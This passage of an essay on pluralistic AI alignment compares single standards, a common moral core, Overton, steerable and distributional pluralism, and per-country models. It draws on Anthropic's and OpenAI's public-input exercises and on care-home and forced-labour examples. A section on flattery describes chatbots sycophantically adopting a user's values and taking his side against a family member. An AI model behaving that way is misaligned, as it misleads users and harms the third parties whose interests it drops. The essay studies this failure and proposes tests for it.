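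Earlier researchers produced a range of views by using several models, each trained for one community, and another model that merged their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to give several views. Using one model may be cheaper, but someone still has to decide which views are reasonable.

The second form is steerable pluralism, in which a model answers from a chosen perspective, such as that of a Catholic or a utilitarian. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts both cultural adaptation and personalisation for individual users as steering. Steering is hard to check because a model can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how well models followed the policies of different organisations. In one area, the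 models' decisions were about equally accurate, even though some models followed an organisation's way of deciding much more closely than others. A chatbot could similarly tell a Catholic that euthanasia is wrong because it is illegal where she lives. She would agree with the verdict, but if the law changed, the chatbot might change its answer while she would still think euthanasia was wrong.

The third form is distributional pluralism, in which a model's answers match those of a particular population:

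probability that the model gives an answer = share of the population that gives it

Sorensen and colleagues recommend matching a model's answers to the spread of opinion in a population for tasks such as simulating that population or trying out a survey. They also report evidence that standard alignment training may make models match populations less well. But matching a population is a poor way to give advice, because a user would receive a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, unless the developer filtered it out.

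### The argument against expecting agreement

Joel Leibo and five colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, object to an assumption they find behind many plans for a single standard. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), they call it the Axiom of Rational Convergence, the idea that rational agents with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would eventually agree on one correct set of beliefs and values. Their main example is a 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI should do what humanity would choose if people knew more, thought faster and had better characters. Smith and Parfit had similar hopes for ideal reasoners.

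Leibo and colleagues think AI safety works better without the axiom of convergence. Their main reasons are that some real disagreements seem to persist despite education, information and time to think, and that a search for the one correct morality can become coercive towards people who do not fit it. They do not claim to have disproved the axiom. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can accept or replace to get different but equally consistent geometries.

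Their first reason is weak evidence about ideal reasoners, because nobody has observed people reasoning under ideal conditions. But a company releasing a chatbot next month has to serve people who disagree now, and even someone who expects everyone to agree in a thousand years can accept that.

In place of a single standard, Leibo and colleagues recommend four principles:

- **Contextual grounding:** an AI system should know about its situation, including people's roles and local customs. A mildly offensive joke may be fine from a comedy-writing assistant but not from a technical support assistant.
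- **Community customisation:** communities should help shape the rules of the systems they use, within limits that the wider society sets.
- **Continual adaptation:** systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval as norms change.
- **Polycentric governance:** users, app developers, platforms and regulators should share authority, so that no one of them controls everything.

The company that makes the underlying model could keep basic safety limits while others adapt the model to their own settings. Those limits would be a version of the common core. But Leibo and colleagues give a reason to doubt that anyone can easily write that core. Children learn the moral rules that all cultures share together with the rules peculiar to their own, and adults may punish violations of both in the same way, so it is hard to tell from inside a culture which of its rules are shared by all.

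They deny that their view is a troubling relativism. Social practices for managing conflict, such as courts and negotiation, can work well or badly, and researchers can study which work well. They also accept widely shared condemnations of acts such as war crimes, but as principles that protect peaceful coexistence rather than timeless truths.

Stability is a weak basis for protecting people too powerless to cause trouble. The American Compromise of 1850 sought peace at the expense of people who had escaped slavery. Leibo and colleagues mention the federal enforcement of school desegregation as a case where the state made people obey a law they disliked. But the main reason to desegregate schools was that segregation wronged black children, and that would have been a good reason even if segregation had been stable. Gabriel's appeal to fairness explains this better than an appeal to stability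 does.

### What developers have done

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution, a list of principles for training a language model. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes the process. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The organisers removed statements they considered irrelevant, hateful or otherwise unsuitable, then merged similar ones among the remaining 275. Software had sorted the voters into two groups with different opinions, and Anthropic kept only the statements that enough people in both groups supported.

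About half the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with those in the one Anthropic's staff wrote. The public put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic then trained one small model on each constitution. People found the two models equally helpful and harmless, but the model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in tests covering nine social categories. Both models gave answers closer to liberals' views than to conservatives'. The public constitution was an experiment, but in 2024 Anthropic added one of its principles, about respecting disabled people, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

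Anthropic kept only the statements that both groups accepted, which left out the deepest disagreements. Some participants wanted AI to put the common good above individual rights, while others wanted it to put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither statement entered the constitution. This is a sensible way to write shared principles, but it doesn't settle what a chatbot should say when those values conflict. The sample was also narrower than "the American public" suggests, because Anthropic invited only people who had recently discussed and read about generative AI.

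Anthropic published a much longer constitution for Claude in January 2026. It absolutely prohibits a few things, such as helping to make weapons that could kill large numbers of people, but lets businesses and users change many of Claude's default behaviours. Where moral traditions disagree, Anthropic wants Claude to emphasise cooperation, compromise and fair terms for living together. This is close to Gabriel's recommendation, but Anthropic itself decided what belonged in the core.

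OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to letting people customise its models within limits designed to reduce real harm. OpenAI's later *Collective alignment* (2025) compared the Model Spec with public opinion. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to at least five prompts. A language model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The main disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

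OpenAI adopted some changes to the Model Spec as a result, postponed others, and rejected others for reasons of principle or practicality. When reviewing the proposals, it considered dangers that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as mass political persuasion. This was a reasonable check on public opinion, but it left the final decision to the company.

The 80% figure calls for some caution because the model that applied the Model Spec had earlier learned from data about human preferences, which may partly explain why it agreed with people. All the participants could read English, and about a third lived in the United States. OpenAI also focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research, much as Anthropic had done.

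Some countries want their own AI models. In August 2025 Humain, a company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched Humain Chat, an Arabic chatbot it said was grounded in Islamic and Middle Eastern culture and values. Such a model could offset some of the Western bias in other chatbots' answers. But Saudis disagree about what Islam requires, and a state-owned company cannot speak for all of them, just as their government could not when it objected to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948.

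### A question about a care home

Suppose Sara's father is 84, has fallen twice this year and can no longer cook. He wants to stay in his flat. Sara works full time and asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to move him into a care home.

The factual part of the answer should be the same under every design, including whether a daily visit from a nurse would make the flat safe enough. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, gives the example of someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain. A good answer would offer various treatments but keep the medical facts and safe doses the same.

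With **one standard for all**, the chatbot applies the same moral standard to Sara wherever she lives. That standard might permit her to move her father into a care home if he will receive good care and she has taken his wishes seriously. Its application can depend on local conditions, as with Hare's rule about driving on the side that local law prescribes, so the chatbot might advise against the move if the only care home nearby is filthy. But if Sara believes that children should look after their parents themselves, the chatbot will treat her belief as a mistake.

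With **a common core**, the chatbot would insist to Sara that her father's wishes count and that she must not trick him into moving. It would let her decide how to weigh her duty to him against her job, and it could ask what she thinks a good daughter would do. If she wants to care for him herself, it could help her plan shorter working hours or ask her brother to share the work. If she thinks visiting every day would be enough, it could help her look for a home nearby.

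A chatbot that presented several views might explain to a woman why a Confucian could think she owes her father personal care, and why someone else could think she owes him good care, whoever provides it. This would be useful if she were undecided, but less so if she had already heard every argument from her relatives.

A chatbot whose answers matched the distribution of opinion would be worse. If 60% of people think the move is acceptable and 40% think it is wrong, the chatbot would give one-word answers in those proportions, and two people who asked Sara's question would get different answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Sara could complain that her answer depended on chance, as a defendant could if his sentence depended on which judge he got.

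Suppose Sara lives in Copenhagen and her father and brother live in Cairo. With a separate model for each country, the answer she got would depend on which one she used. A Danish model might tell her that the move is fine, while an Egyptian model tells her brother that it is shameful. Each sibling would then enter the family argument with a chatbot's support. It is also unclear which country's model should advise a family that lives in both.

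The common core suits this question best because it protects Sara's father from deception and lets the family decide what they owe one another. The chatbot could also present several views if Sara asked for them.

### When someone else would suffer serious harm

Now suppose Sara plans to keep her father at home by hiring a live-in carer from abroad. She intends to take the carer's passport and lock the flat at night so the carer can't leave. Sara says every family she knows does this, and asks the chatbot to help write the house rules.

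Under a single standard, the chatbot should refuse in every country to help an employer take a carer's passport and lock her in, since this is a way of forcing her to work. This approach needs no limit on adaptation, because it never varies the moral principles. But the carer's protection depends entirely on the standard. If the people who wrote it saw nothing wrong with this treatment, the chatbot would help employers everywhere do it.

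With a common moral core, the chatbot should adapt to Sara's values only as far as the carer's freedom allows. Sara may decide how much of her own time to give her father, but she may not force someone else to care for him. On Gabriel's approach, this is because nobody behind a veil of ignorance would accept a rule that let employers lock up their carers, since they might turn out to be the carer. The chatbot could still adapt how it refuses. For example, it might acknowledge that Sara wants to honour her father, then help her find a carer who is free to leave.

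If the chatbot presents every view that is reasonable by Sorensen and colleagues' definition, it may not protect the carer. Where many families approve of the practice, their view could count as reasonable unless the developer excludes it as unsafe. Matching the distribution of opinion would be worse, because if 30% of the population approved, the chatbot would approve in 30% of its answers. Sorensen and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest limiting the answers to a reasonable range, but this requires a fixed limit taken from the common core.

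Separate models have no shared limit on what they will help with. One country's model might refuse to write Sara's house rules while another country's model writes them. A country's laws might protect the carer, but a foreign worker usually has no vote there and little influence over the people who build its model. If every model had to respect the carer's freedom, the separate models would also share a core.

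Leibo and colleagues would presumably keep a rule against forced labour among the basic safeguards. Their concern with preventing destabilising conflict doesn't fully explain that rule, since a carer who can't leave the flat is unlikely to destabilise anything. A better reason for it is that she has a claim not to be treated this way.

People disagree about what counts as harm, so a developer cannot settle where adaptation should stop just by ruling out serious harm. Some of the Brahmans of Bhubaneswar, who feared for a dead father's soul if his son ate chicken too soon, might also think that a care home would gravely harm a dying man by neglecting his religious rites. A chatbot should take that belief seriously when advising a family that holds it, for example by suggesting a home that allows the rites, but it should not forbid other families to use care homes because of it. Protection from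 being locked up is different, because a carer can want it whatever she believes about souls. The developer would still have to defend this distinction as a moral judgement, and some cases will be borderline.

### Flattery, stereotypes and imposed morality

A chatbot that adapts to its user may tell him what he wants to hear. Suppose Sara's brother says daughters in their culture look after their parents, and asks for help persuading her to leave her job. If the chatbot adopts his values, it takes his side against Sara, who belongs to the same culture and may understand it differently. The official made the same mistake with the widow by consulting only the village elders.

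A developer could test for this by giving the chatbot the same dispute twice, once as the brother tells it and once as Sara does. The chatbot might reasonably help each sibling express their own view, but its judgement of who owes what should not depend on which of them is asking. This test applies Hare's demand for consistency to a machine. Dhingra describes the corresponding failure, sycophancy, as a collapse into simple agreement when users should have received personal help.

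The danger of flattery is also a reason to be cautious about letting users choose their chatbots' values. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want people and communities to decide which kind of flourishing their AI systems should promote, so that developers don't impose a hidden ideal on them in the name of kindness. They reject the idea that a system should satisfy every preference, however inappropriate. Their distinction between guidance users have agreed to and goals experts impose is useful for Sara's decisions about her own life, but her consent cannot settle how her father or the carer may be treated.

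The chatbot may also stereotype users by adapting to values they don't hold. Sara's name is common in both Denmark and Egypt, and even if she writes in Arabic, she may have no objection to care homes. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad categories can hide the differences between people within a group. Zewail and her colleagues found that models also misjudge what people in many non-Western countries value. Guessing a user's values from their nationality could therefore make advice worse.

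Knowing a user's culture better would help but would not remove the problem. *Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) uses the anthropologists' example of a wink, which looks just like a twitch to anyone who records only the eyelid's movement. Likewise, moving a father into a care home may be abandonment in one family and devotion in another. The simplest remedy is for the chatbot to ask Sara what the move would mean to her and her father. If she doesn't want to say, it can explain more than one view without guessing which is hers.

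Critics of a single standard usually object that its makers impose their own morality on everyone else. Schmer-Galunder, an anthropologist, argues that aligning AI with "human" values often means aligning it with Western values in practice, and that technical skill does not qualify people to interpret other cultures. She wants affected communities to have more authority over how AI developers interpret their values. She also admits that anthropologists spent much of their discipline's early history classifying peoples for colonial governments.

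This is a strong objection to a company deciding, for every family in the world, what someone like Sara owes her father. It is a weaker objection to a core that stops the chatbot from helping people lock up their carers. Some employers will see even this as an imposition, but without it the chatbot would help them impose something much worse on the carer. Separate models for each country would also be an imposition on some people, because those who dissent from their country's morality may have no other model to use.

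The core could still be mistaken. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, for much the same reason that MacAskill fears value lock-in. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) notes that this worry about technology long predates modern AI. Developers should therefore be able to revise the core. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, for example, describes the Model Spec as an evolving document. But if a company can easily revise the core, it can also remove rules that protect people who have no influence over the company.

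A developer that published its rules and its reasons for changing them would help outsiders object in time. Consulting people again after drafting the changes would also help. In its 2025 exercise, OpenAI did not ask the participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant. A developer should also consult people who may never use its chatbot but are affected by its advice, such as elderly parents and their paid carers.
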